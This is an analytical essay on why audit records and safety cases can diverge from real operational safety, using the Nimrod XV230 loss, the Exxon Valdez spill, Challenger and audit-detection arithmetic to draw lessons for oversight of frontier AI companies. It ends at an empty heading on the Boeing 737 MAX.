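# What aviation, nuclear power and finance show about the limits of audit records, and what carries over to AI

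## What an audit checks and what keeps a running system safe

Airlines, nuclear operators and banks record the steps they take to control risk, and auditors periodically check those records. The records can be complete and approved while the system they describe is failing. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Officials had signed off its safety case, a document arguing that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) he blamed a culture of "paper safety".

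Companies that build the most capable AI models are acquiring similar paperwork. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that they hold security certificates and commission outside groups to test their models, but that there was little evidence at the end of 2025 that anyone checked their wider organisational controls.

*Documented compliance* means records showing that people took the required steps or that the required controls exist. *Operational assurance* means justified confidence that a system is safe as it runs now, including confidence that someone or something will stop it in time if it is not. An organisation can have extensive documented compliance and still have very little operational assurance.

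### The kinds of check, and the power to stop

An audit is a periodic check, usually on a sample, of whether an organisation's records or practices meet stated criteria. For example, a restaurant chain might send someone to read a month of fridge-temperature logs at one branch. The international standard on the subject, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), counts as audit evidence any relevant records, statements of fact or other information that an auditor can verify, so an auditor may look well beyond documents. According to the standard's 2018 edition, auditors sample because their time and resources are limited, and confidence in their conclusions is closely tied to how they sample.

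Certification is a formal statement, normally from an independent body, that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. A driving licence, for example, can still be valid decades after an examiner watched the driver for less than an hour. In some industries, the regulator lets a company's own staff make compliance findings on the regulator's behalf. This is called delegated certification.

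A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a school planning a canoeing trip might set out the hazards of the river in that month and explain why the instructors, life jackets and water level make the trip acceptable. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's guidance on ASEMS Online, distinguishes the case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report, which summarises its arguments. People easily confuse the two. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave cites, thought the biggest trap was to treat producing the document as the goal.

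An inspection is a direct examination of the thing itself. A mechanic who measures a car's braking force at its annual roadworthiness test is inspecting the car, and the service history in the glovebox doesn't come into it. (Accountants also use the word for reading documents, which can cause confusion.)

Continuous monitoring is the observation of a running system often enough to act before a fault causes serious harm, as a smoke alarm does in a kitchen. The glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* from NIST, the US standards institute, explains "continuous" as a frequency sufficient to support decisions about risk. A slow leak might need a check once a day, and a trading algorithm might need one every few milliseconds. Gomez and colleagues use the term continuous *auditing* for automated, ongoing assessment of controls and risks, which can confirm that a company's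 alarms are switched on without detecting whether there is a fire.

Stop authority is the recognised power of a person, device or regulator to halt an operation without the consent of those who profit from it. A boxing referee, for example, can end a fight that the promoter, the broadcaster and both boxers want to continue. Unlike everything above, stop authority is a power to act, and checking cannot create it.

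### Four questions that people often merge

Someone who asks whether a safety control is "in place" may be asking whether it exists on paper, whether anyone carried it out, whether it works, or whether someone will act when it fails.

The installation certificate for a smoke alarm in a rented flat records that this control exists, but not whether anyone tests the alarm each month or whether it would sound in a real fire. It also doesn't show whether the landlord would replace a dead alarm promptly or ignore the tenant's report.

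A system can pass an audit check and still fail when it is needed. Landlord Today's *Alarms fail to go off in nearly 500 flat fires* (2025) reports an analysis of fire service data for medium and high-rise flats in England in the year to March 2025. In nearly 500 fires a smoke alarm was present but did not operate, so an auditor could have truthfully ticked "alarm fitted" for each of those flats. Of those fires, 44 led to at least one death or to a casualty who needed at least first aid or a precautionary check. Most of the alarms ran on mains power, and missing or defective batteries explained only 17 cases. The analysis comes from a firm that sells fire-safety compliance software, though the underlying data are official.

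The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows a different gap, between having a policy and carrying it out. Gomez and colleagues note that the company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

The wording of standards can hide the difference between doing the planned work and getting the intended result. ISO's definition of effectiveness combines the two, as the extent to which "planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". For example, a factory can run every training session in its plan and still have workers who cannot find the shut-off valve.

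It would be wrong, though, to conclude that audits only ever look at paper. The American regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, keeps several of the questions apart in its rules for auditing financial controls. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) an auditor tests the *design* of a control by asking whether it would prevent or detect serious errors if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. The auditor then tests its *operation*: whether the control is in fact running as designed, and whether the person who performs it has that authority and competence. The rules rank four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily yield, from least to most:

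- asking people about the control
- watching them operate it
- reading the relevant documents
- performing the control again independently

An auditor cannot conclude that a control is effective just by asking about it. Sensibly, the rules generally require less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

A thorough auditor can learn a good deal about whether a control works, but the opinion applies only as of the company's year-end. The auditor can also confirm that a person has the authority to act without learning whether that person will use it when something goes wrong.

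Many audits are less thorough than this. Haddon-Cave quotes evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, where a former railway inspector, Major Holden, complained that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Holden blamed auditors' lack of skill and their belief that they only had to compare practice with the accepted safety case. Hardly anyone asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. This is one experienced witness's opinion, but *The Nimrod Review* made much the same complaint about military audits eight years later.

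An auditor's findings depend heavily on the material the organisation hands over. Gomez and colleagues sort this material into four types. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends. Procedures and system documentation show whether its controls are well designed. Interviews, walkthroughs and incident records show whether staff follow those procedures under pressure, and technical material such as system logs shows whether automated controls work. An auditor who receives only policies and procedures therefore cannot assess daily practice.

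Audit findings also become outdated. By the same account, internal auditors typically audit high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. If a control breaks the week after an audit, the latest report will remain favourable until the next one.

The table compares the kinds of check on the four questions. Its entries follow from the definitions above and assume that each check is done competently, though real checks often fall short of that.

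| Kind of check | Does the control exist on paper? | Did anyone carry it out? | Does it work? | Will someone act when it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of records only | Yes | Only that a record of the step exists | No | No |
| Audit that repeats the control | Yes | Yes, for the sample | Yes, for the sample and period tested | Only whether the person has authority |
| Certification | Yes, at the date of issue | As far as the audit or test behind it went | As far as the audit or test behind it went | Rarely |
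| Safety case | Yes | Only through the evidence it cites | Only through the evidence it cites | Only if the evidence covers the response |
| Inspection | No | Sometimes, from traces of the work | Yes, on the day | No |
| Continuous monitoring | No | Yes, for steps that leave a signal | Yes, for whatever the sensors cover | No |
| Drill or real stop | No | Yes, for the stop procedure | Yes, for the stop mechanism | Yes, on that occasion |

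The last column is the emptiest. Even continuous monitoring, the strongest check on whether a system is working now, only produces a signal that people may ignore.

### From a fault to a halt

A fault leads to a safe halt only if five conditions are met. There must be a signal, a person or device must receive it, and the receiver must have the power to act and must then act. The action must bring the system to a safe state, meaning that it has halted and no longer threatens serious harm.

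If a bearing starts to fail on a fairground ride, the passengers' safety depends on several things. The bearing has to make a noise, and the operator has to be at his post and able to hear it over the music. He needs the authority to stop the ride without calling the owner, who has a financial reason to keep it running. The stop button has to work. The ride also has to stop in a safe position, because passengers left hanging upside down at the top are still in danger.

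If any step fails, the whole sequence fails. Suppose that each of the five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The sequence then works about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly one fault in four gets through even though each step looks reliable when checked on its own. In real organisations the steps are seldom independent. One round of budget cuts can remove the spare sensor, the second operator and the practice drills together, so multiplying may give too high or too low a figure, depending on how the failures cluster. All five steps must also finish before the fault does its damage.

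An *operating limit* strengthens the middle of the sequence. It is a measured boundary, and crossing it requires a set action, up to shutdown. For example, a restaurant might require staff to throw food away if the fridge has been above a certain temperature for a certain number of hours. The cook then doesn't have to weigh the cost of the meat against a vague worry, or persuade a manager, because people who were not under pressure made the decision earlier.

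A warning signal is not enough unless someone acts on it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a set of steps for managing security and privacy risk in computer systems, lists among the outcomes of its monitoring stage that staff analyse the output and respond to it. A company that collects alerts but never reads them has not completed that stage. Staff also need the means to respond, as well as the authority and willingness. The Nimrod's crew could not reach the fire, and no automatic system covered the part of the fuselage where it began.

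Before a fault occurs, auditors can check that the sensor's calibration is current, that the rota puts someone at the desk at night, that the written rules allow the operator to stop the ride alone, and that he has practised doing it. These checks are useful, but an audit is not one of the five steps, and the auditor is usually not present on the day of the fault.

### What records are good for

Records are still worth keeping. They make parts and decisions traceable. If a batch of bolts turns out to be brittle, a manufacturer with good records can find every machine that contains one without searching them all. Records also make people accountable, because a signature identifies who must later explain a decision. And they let investigators learn from accidents. The Nimrod inquiry went through 30 years of the aircraft's design, maintenance and operation, which nobody could do from memory.

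Records can also be better evidence than a site visit. The PCAOB ranks reading documents above watching someone operate a control, presumably because people behave well when an auditor is in the room, and documents cover the rest of the year. That ranking is for finance, where the record is often part of the control. A manager's signature on a payment approval releases the money, whereas a signature on a valve check only reports the valve's condition, and the valve can still be stuck.

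Monitoring also produces records, in the form of logs, so monitoring and record-keeping are compatible. Haddon-Cave objected to paperwork that had become a "comfort blanket", but he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them in a much shorter form, renamed "Risk Cases", with front-line maintainers and operators taking a major part in writing them. It is useful to ask which of the four questions a record bears on, and for what date.

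### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theories of organisations explain how a record might come to differ from the practice it describes. Investigators can use them to decide where to look, but a plausible mechanism may be rare.

Accident reports often show in detail how a failure happened, but they don't show how often audits succeed, because investigators write them only after a loss. When an auditor finds a cracked part and a mechanic replaces it, there is no accident to investigate, so someone who reads only accident reports will see almost only failed audits. Hindsight adds to the distortion, because a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been surrounded by hundreds of harmless ones. Enforcement cases in finance have a similar bias, since regulators choose which firms to pursue, and a settlement may reflect bargaining as well as fact.

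Calculating a failure rate requires counts of successes as well as failures. For example, nobody can calculate a rate from the nearly 500 silent smoke alarms without knowing how many alarms sounded. Statistical studies can supply such comparisons, but inspectors tend to visit the worst sites, which can make inspection look useless or even harmful unless researchers correct for it. Experiments that assign inspections at random avoid this problem, but they cover only the industries and outcomes where researchers could run them.

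Reports of AI incidents are recent and few, and the company involved has often written the main account. They can show that a particular kind of failure is possible and, where the logs are good, who noticed it and how long the response took. Laws, contracts and company policies show only what an outside assessor or regulator is allowed to see and stop, not whether anyone would use those powers against a profitable system.

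## Theories of why records and practice come apart

People sometimes forge safety records. Sociologists and safety researchers have also tried to explain how honest people can fill in every form correctly and still lose awareness of the danger. Several of their explanations could apply to the same organisation.

### Making work auditable

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known explanation of why records and practice diverge in the 1990s. Auditors who visit a hospital or a university rarely have the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they look at the organisation's own quality-control system, such as its targets and review records. An organisation that wants to pass therefore has to build a system that produces records auditors can check. One of Power's examples is British university research, which public funding bodies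 began to grade in the 1980s. Graders can compare publications more easily than ideas, so academics gained a reason to produce whatever kinds of publication scored well.

Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. Staff may begin to work for the measure, or they may keep the audited paperwork separate from the real work, so the auditor learns only about the paperwork. When a scandal follows, people tend to call for more auditing. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power still held that audit trails create the conditions for more audit trails, but he allowed that auditing can also add value.

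Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* criticises Power but acknowledges that his terms have spread far beyond accounting. Their popularity is poor evidence that he is right. A better test would compare how people spend their time before and after auditors arrive. If Power is right, effort should shift towards activities that leave a record. If it stays where it was, his explanation fails for that organisation.

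Kristine Størkersen, a Norwegian safety researcher, uses the term "auditism" for an extreme form of this problem. It occurs whenever the idea of an audit shapes how people organise, do or talk about their work. Most of her interviews were with people in shipping and fish farming, where regulators want each company's safety management system to fit its own operations but also to be auditable. An auditor who has never seen a vessel can check a standard system much more easily than an unusual one, so many owners buy a ready-made system that reliably satisfies auditors. An officer on a ship that carries fish feed said this made it easy for the owner to get a clean audit, and that nobody would then adapt the system to the ship.

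Størkersen thinks oversized systems can increase risk because they use up attention. One captain complained that he spent time signing papers when he should have been a good sailor. A fish farm manager still wanted a procedure for every task, expecting to be blamed if something went wrong without one. These interviews show how the pressure feels, but they don't establish that paperwork adds risk, since sailors in a very safe fleet might complain about it too. If crews with bought-in systems handled emergencies as well as crews whose companies wrote their own, Størkersen's worry would look exaggerated.

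Managers may accept such paperwork in good faith. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities whose main purpose is to manage safety ("safety work"), such as risk-assessment meetings, from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). The safety of work is very hard to measure, because a site with no injuries this year may have been safe or merely lucky. Managers can easily count meetings, so evidence of safety work takes the place of the missing evidence that injuries are being prevented. Rae and Provan still see a use for safety work, because a company that couldn't convince outsiders it was doing enough for safety would be unable to carry on its main business.

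Their account fits the findings of *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), a study of safety professionals at work. The professionals concentrated on administration, on proving safety to outsiders and on affirming that their organisation valued it. They struggled to get the physical workplace changed, and often could not state an objective for their work. The explanation would be doubtful if managers elsewhere routinely dropped safety activities after learning that the activities prevented no injuries.

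Auditors can make the same substitution. *The process safety audit*, Allford's review of auditing in high-hazard industries, quotes the panel that examined BP's American refineries after the 2005 Texas City disaster. The panel was concerned that BP's audits mainly checked that legally required management systems were in place, and apparently did not establish whether those systems delivered the desired safety. British investigators similarly complained that auditors at Buncefield, a fuel site that caught fire later that year, had not checked whether staff were using the systems. Allford's references also include a guide for those being audited on how to take control of an audit from the auditors.

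### Plans for disasters that nobody can control

Emergency plans are harder to check than most records because they describe events that haven't happened. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls many of them "fantasy documents". He told Grist (2010) that these plans reassure people that a risk is under control when nobody knows how to control it.

*Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) examines the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil firms, wrote the plan. State regulators insisted that it cover a spill of 200,000 barrels, which Alyeska called "highly unlikely" and dealt with in about two pages. Alyeska assumed a five-knot wind, low waves, good visibility, flawless communications and full cooperation between agencies. It expected to recover half the oil at sea, and the regulators approved the plan.

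In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there and lost about 260,000 barrels of oil. Clarke reports that 4,000 gallons of dispersant were on hand, but an effective response needed nearly 500,000. Some people blamed poor execution, because the water was calm for the first two days and a quicker team might have contained the slick. Clarke doubted that any amount of floating barrier would have held so much oil. If he was right, the plan itself was the problem.

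Clarke also rejected greed as a sufficient explanation, because regulators who did not profit from oil had accepted the plan. In his view, everyone involved had learned from 12 years without a catastrophe to discount bad news and attend to good news, a habit he calls the "disqualification heuristic". Admitting the truth would also have been awkward. After he presented his ideas to regulators and oil executives at a conference, one man told him privately that Clarke was probably right, but that "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it".

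Lee Clarke's examples also include the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which, according to a review on his website, set out who would replace dead managers. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters. Oil companies were still providing examples two decades after the Alaska spill. SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place* describes a 2010 congressional hearing on five companies' plans for spills in the Gulf of Mexico, all from one small subcontractor. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there, and three gave a telephone number for an expert who had died in 2005.

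Clarke points out that not all emergency plans are like this. Airline pilots and nuclear operators rehearse accidents in simulators, where a bad plan soon becomes obvious. His theory applies where people cannot control a hazard but need to appear as if they can. The theory would be weaker if planners in such industries usually included storms and broken radios in their scenarios, and if their employers kept operating after admitting that the response would fail.

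### How practice moves away from the rules

Records and practice can also diverge when the work changes but the paperwork stays the same. Hollnagel's *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done* contrasts "work-as-imagined" with "work-as-done". Whoever writes a procedure has to imagine the work beforehand, and the people who do the work adjust when they meet conditions the writer did not foresee. For example, a nurse may find that a pump is missing, borrow one from next door and give the drug on time. The chart shows that the drug was given but not that the pump was missing, so managers don't learn about the shortage and the next nurse has the same trouble.

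Hollnagel and Clay-Williams use the two terms without insisting that one version of the work is right and the other wrong. The nurse's departure from procedure may have kept the patient safe, so an auditor who finds such a departure has not necessarily found a danger.

This theory's weakness is that its general form is almost impossible to refute, because every description leaves something out. A narrower claim about a particular job can be refuted. If observers found that staff in an unpredictable job followed the written procedure closely and still got good results, Hollnagel would be wrong about that job.

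Small adjustments can also add up to a fatal accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the American space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, judged that the joint still had a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable, and flights continued. When more damage appeared on later flights, it seemed normal because the shuttles had returned safely.

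On the night before the last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't support the advice with the kind of data NASA expected, and their own managers overruled them. Vaughan calls the whole process the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, NASA's staff had largely followed their rules and documented their decisions in formal reviews. The records were true, but the people who kept them had gradually changed what counted as acceptable.

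The obvious rival explanation is that managers knew the danger and took the risk anyway. Documents showing that they privately thought the O-rings were unsafe all along would support that view over Vaughan's. Her wider claim would be weaker if organisations usually tightened their limits after a harmless anomaly, and a study of one disaster cannot show whether they do.

### The dispute over safety cases

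Some critics think that safety cases, which are records arguing that a system is safe, encourage people to deceive themselves. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer writing a safety case will look for reasons why the system is safe and may overlook reasons why it isn't. A regulator who reads the case may then think the same way. The problem is worse if the engineer writes the case after the design is complete, when changes are expensive.

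Leveson prefers requiring companies to follow a specified process. In *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a company following such a process cannot choose which information the regulator sees. Critics also worry about the time involved. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the term "Paperwork Culture" for workplaces where employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make them true, and links this culture to the loss of the Nimrod.

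Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research and defend safety cases, call the concern about confirmation bias credible but reject the idea that engineers only ever write the case at the end. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

One remedy is to have someone independent attack the argument. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, says that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason, and that Leveson neglects their role. He agrees with her that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe, but says that detailed rules have the same problem, since they implicitly promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson had also written that offshore oil and some other industries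 with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and says that North Sea data do not support it. But the data he cites begin several years after safety cases were introduced there, so they cannot show what changed. Wilkinson helped develop the British regime, so he has experience with it but also a reason to defend it.

In the same mailing-list thread, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who make compliance findings on behalf of the American aviation regulator. His question presupposes that it doesn't, and accident investigations can test whether that is true.

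Another remedy is to have authors record and answer possible objections to their own argument, called defeaters, as in the method Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. They also explain how evidence from running the system can adjust the confidence that the argument provides. Testing alone can't demonstrate a low enough failure rate for critical aircraft systems, because even 1,000 copies would have to run for more than a century. Engineers therefore start with, say, 95% confidence that the system has no critical fault, and add to it by testing.

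Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system is sound, and a faulty system would fail on average once in 1,000 hours. If the system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it is faulty falls from 5% to about 2%, by Bayes' rule. But if the argument behind their confidence was biased and they should have been only 50% confident, the chance after the same test is about 27%. Operating experience can correct an optimistic case, but only slowly, and 1,000 hours without a failure is almost no evidence against a fault that appears once in a million hours.

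On this evidence, Leveson identifies a real weakness but doesn't show that her alternative avoids it. Engineers who follow a required process still have to decide which hazards to take seriously. As Wilkinson says, accidents are too rare to settle the question quickly. But researchers could plant faults in a design, give it to several teams, ask some for a safety case and others for a required hazard analysis, and count the faults each team finds. If the safety-case teams found as many, Leveson's objection would be much weaker.

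### How long a fault can last between audits

Whatever causes records to differ from practice, someone has to notice the difference in time. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long that takes when a periodic audit is the only check.

Suppose that auditors come every T days and that a fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between visits. Each audit has a probability p of finding the fault, independently of the other audits. On average the fault arises halfway between two visits, so auditors get their first chance to find it after T/2 days. The average number of audits they need is 1/p, just as it takes two tosses of a coin, on average, to get a head. The first audit comes at the end of the initial wait, and each of the remaining 1/p − 1 audits adds another T days. The mean time to detection is therefore:

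T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With an annual audit (T = 365) that finds a given fault half the time (p = 0.5), this comes to about 548 days. One fault in eight survives three audits and so lasts more than two years. A perfect annual audit would still take about 183 days on average to find a fault, while a daily check that catches it only one time in ten would take 9.5 days.

Sampling lowers p, the chance that an audit finds a given fault. If auditors visit one of a company's ten sites each year, chosen at random, and find every fault there, they have a one-in-ten chance each year of finding a fault that exists at only one site. On average, they take nine and a half years to detect it.

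Finding the fault is only useful if there is still time to act. A stop prevents serious harm when:

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time to serious harm

All of these are measured from when the fault arises. Suppose that a fault will cause serious harm in 30 days, and that managers need four days to decide and one day to shut down, so an auditor has to find it within 25 days. With the annual audit above, the chance that a visit falls in those 25 days and finds the fault is 25/365 × 0.5, or about 3%.

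Fast detection doesn't help if people are slow to decide. Alaskan officials were aboard the *Exxon Valdez* within hours, and one of them telephoned Alyeska's president, who allegedly did not believe the news and went back to sleep. The barge meant to carry the floating barriers had been unloaded, which added ten hours to the delay. An official told Clarke it was as if a pilot who had lost an engine had radioed the airline's chief executive to ask what to do. By the third day, winds of 70 miles per hour made it too dangerous to reach the ship.

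The formula overestimates detection time when workers notice a fault before any auditor does, which happens often. It underestimates detection time if the auditor's report takes weeks to arrive, or if staff tidy up before an announced visit. It also leaves out the possibility that a fault becomes easier to see as it grows, so that p rises over time.

The most dangerous assumption is that each audit has an independent chance of finding a given fault. Suppose auditors always find half of all faults and never find the other half, because they don't know to look for them. Any single audit still finds a fault half the time, so p still appears to be 0.5. But the auditors find the visible faults after about 183 days on average and never find the rest, however many audits they do. Even with a milder difference, where auditors find half of all faults with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with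 a probability of 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but mean time to detection rises from 548 days to about five years.

Repeated audits often share a blind spot. Allford describes a survey of large multinational companies in which more than half drew their auditors entirely from other sites in the same business. These auditors know where problems tend to go unnoticed, but they may have the same flaws as the colleagues they audit. Bringing in outsiders doesn't help much if they use the company's own criteria. Once NASA had accepted damage to the shuttle's O-rings as normal, an auditor who compared each flight with NASA's current limits could have passed the shuttle every time.

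## Accident investigations in aviation

Air accident investigators can often compare an aircraft's paperwork with the aircraft itself or its wreckage. The Nimrod inquiry found that two organisations had signed off a safety case containing basic errors. Investigators found that regulators had approved a Boeing flight-control system without complete information about it. Investigators later found that Boeing factory workers had opened part of a fuselage without recording it.

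### The fire on Nimrod XV230

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the loss of Nimrod XV230 over southern Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling from a tanker aircraft over Helmand, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. They carried out emergency drills, sent a Mayday and turned towards Kandahar. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning.

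The danger came from the aircraft's layout. A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried air at about 400 degrees through a compartment low in the fuselage. During in-flight refuelling, fuel could overflow through a relief valve just ahead of that compartment, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep into it through joints and seals. The manufacturers created this hazard in three stages: Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

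On the most likely account, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator that Britain set up after the accident, notes that the valve and the duct were working as designed and that the crew flew the aircraft correctly. A mechanic could have checked the aircraft for worn or broken parts that morning and passed it. The fault was in the design, and a safety case is supposed to find such faults.

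Some doubt about the cause remains. Enemy forces nearby cut short the work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's board of inquiry thought a leaking fuel coupling was as likely a source as an overflow, while Haddon-Cave thought the overflow more likely. BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, maintained that the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

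### How the Nimrod safety case won approval

British regulations began to require safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

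The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the case was accepted. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, so the percentages can't be added together. One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the cross-feed duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. The Review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

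Either of the other two organisations could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team signed without reading them carefully, then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". Each organisation was relying on the others to have done the work, so the approvals were not the independent checks they appeared to be.

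The engineers also got basic facts about the aircraft wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual describes.

| Subject | Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the compartment | A system would detect and suppress a fire | The compartment had no such system |
| Use of the hot duct | Only during engine start | Routine use throughout flight |
| Insulation on the hot ducts | It kept the surface cooler than the air inside | It had gaps, some parts were bare and some were in poor condition |
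| Leaks from fuel couplings | About one in a million flying hours | About one a fortnight by 2006 |

The last of these errors was very large. A rate of one leak in a million flying hours implies that a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would have a leak about once a century. Maintainers could have corrected that rate from their own experience, and any of the aircrew who used the extra air conditioning could have corrected the entry on the duct. But the people who operated the aircraft at RAF Kinloss didn't know the original safety case existed, and the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

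Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is the confirmation bias that Leveson warns about. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 17 years old at the time of the accident and the RAF had begun to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s.

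### Why audits did not catch the errors

Haddon-Cave criticised safety-case audits in general because they tended to examine the process and not the substance. An auditor who examines the process checks whether the project team has a hazard log, whether it held its meetings and whether the right people signed. To find the problem with hazard H73, an auditor would have had to open the log, pick that hazard and look for the fire-suppression system in the aircraft.

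That explanation is incomplete, because even an auditor who cared only about process should have objected to a sign-off with 40% of the hazards open. The project team had also departed from its own safety management plan and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Part of the problem, then, was that nobody carried out the audit the process required.

The Ministry of Defence had meanwhile weakened its other checks. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* lists full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety among the losses of those years. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. The leader of the Nimrod project team told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him.

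There had been warnings, but the people who received them either explained them away or had no system for putting them together. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet reported low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between resources and demands. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". Nobody was tracking the trend in fuel leaks.

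### The reforms and their critics

The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). The authority opened on 1 April 2010 as a single regulator for military flying. Atherton (2014) describes it as an organisation of 250 people under a senior RAF officer accountable to the defence secretary. It can audit the armed services and issue directives that require immediate action on an aircraft. Engineers responsible for airworthiness can contact it without going through their superiors.

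The government didn't give the new authority every power that Haddon-Cave wanted. The armed services still decided whether an aircraft was fit to fly (its "release to service"), and the authority could only give assurance on that decision. In a *Spectator* comment, *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, Blackburn objected that responsibility seemed to stop with senior officers and that ministers would not be directly accountable for another accident.

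In 2012, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* marked many recommendations as completed, but some of the entries reveal little about what was happening in practice. Haddon-Cave had recommended regulating the analysis of maintenance data, which might have exposed the Nimrod's fuel leaks. The panel recorded this as complete because the requirement was now in the regulations, and added that the analysis itself "remains work in progress". That was justified, since the recommendation asked only for regulation, but a reader who counted completed recommendations would have learned little about whether anyone was analysing the data. The panel also found that the authority had never been fully staffed, and one commander complained about how long the authority's audit reports took to reach the unit concerned.

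One of the four rejected recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases". Haddon-Cave had complained that the people writing them argue that an aircraft is safe when they should be asking what might make it unsafe. The new name was meant to shift their attention to the risks. The government kept the old name but accepted much of the substance, including a single, concise case for each type of aircraft that lasts for the type's whole life. The Ministry of Defence's current policy, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), still uses the term "safety cases".

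The underlying problem persisted after the reforms. The authority says in its manual that its audits found people poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case. Too often, the case was "simply a repository" for evidence, with no argument to connect it. A new name might have helped a little, but there is no evidence either way.

Critics have also attacked the Review. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaign website, traces the decline in airworthiness to a policy that an RAF supply branch developed in 1987. It accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding evidence of this and dating the failures to 1998. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, objects that he blamed a general for savings of 20% but praised an earlier chief engineer who was in post during three successive cuts of 28% to the airworthiness budget.

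The website is openly partisan, and its claims need checking against the original documents. But some of the Review's own evidence supports it. The 1998 team wrote that its findings agreed with those of safety surveys from the previous two years, so at least some of the trouble began before the cuts Haddon-Cave emphasised. If the critics are right, he spread the blame unfairly among individuals. They don't dispute that the safety case was bad, and they credit the project team's leader with commissioning one when his predecessors had not.

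### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

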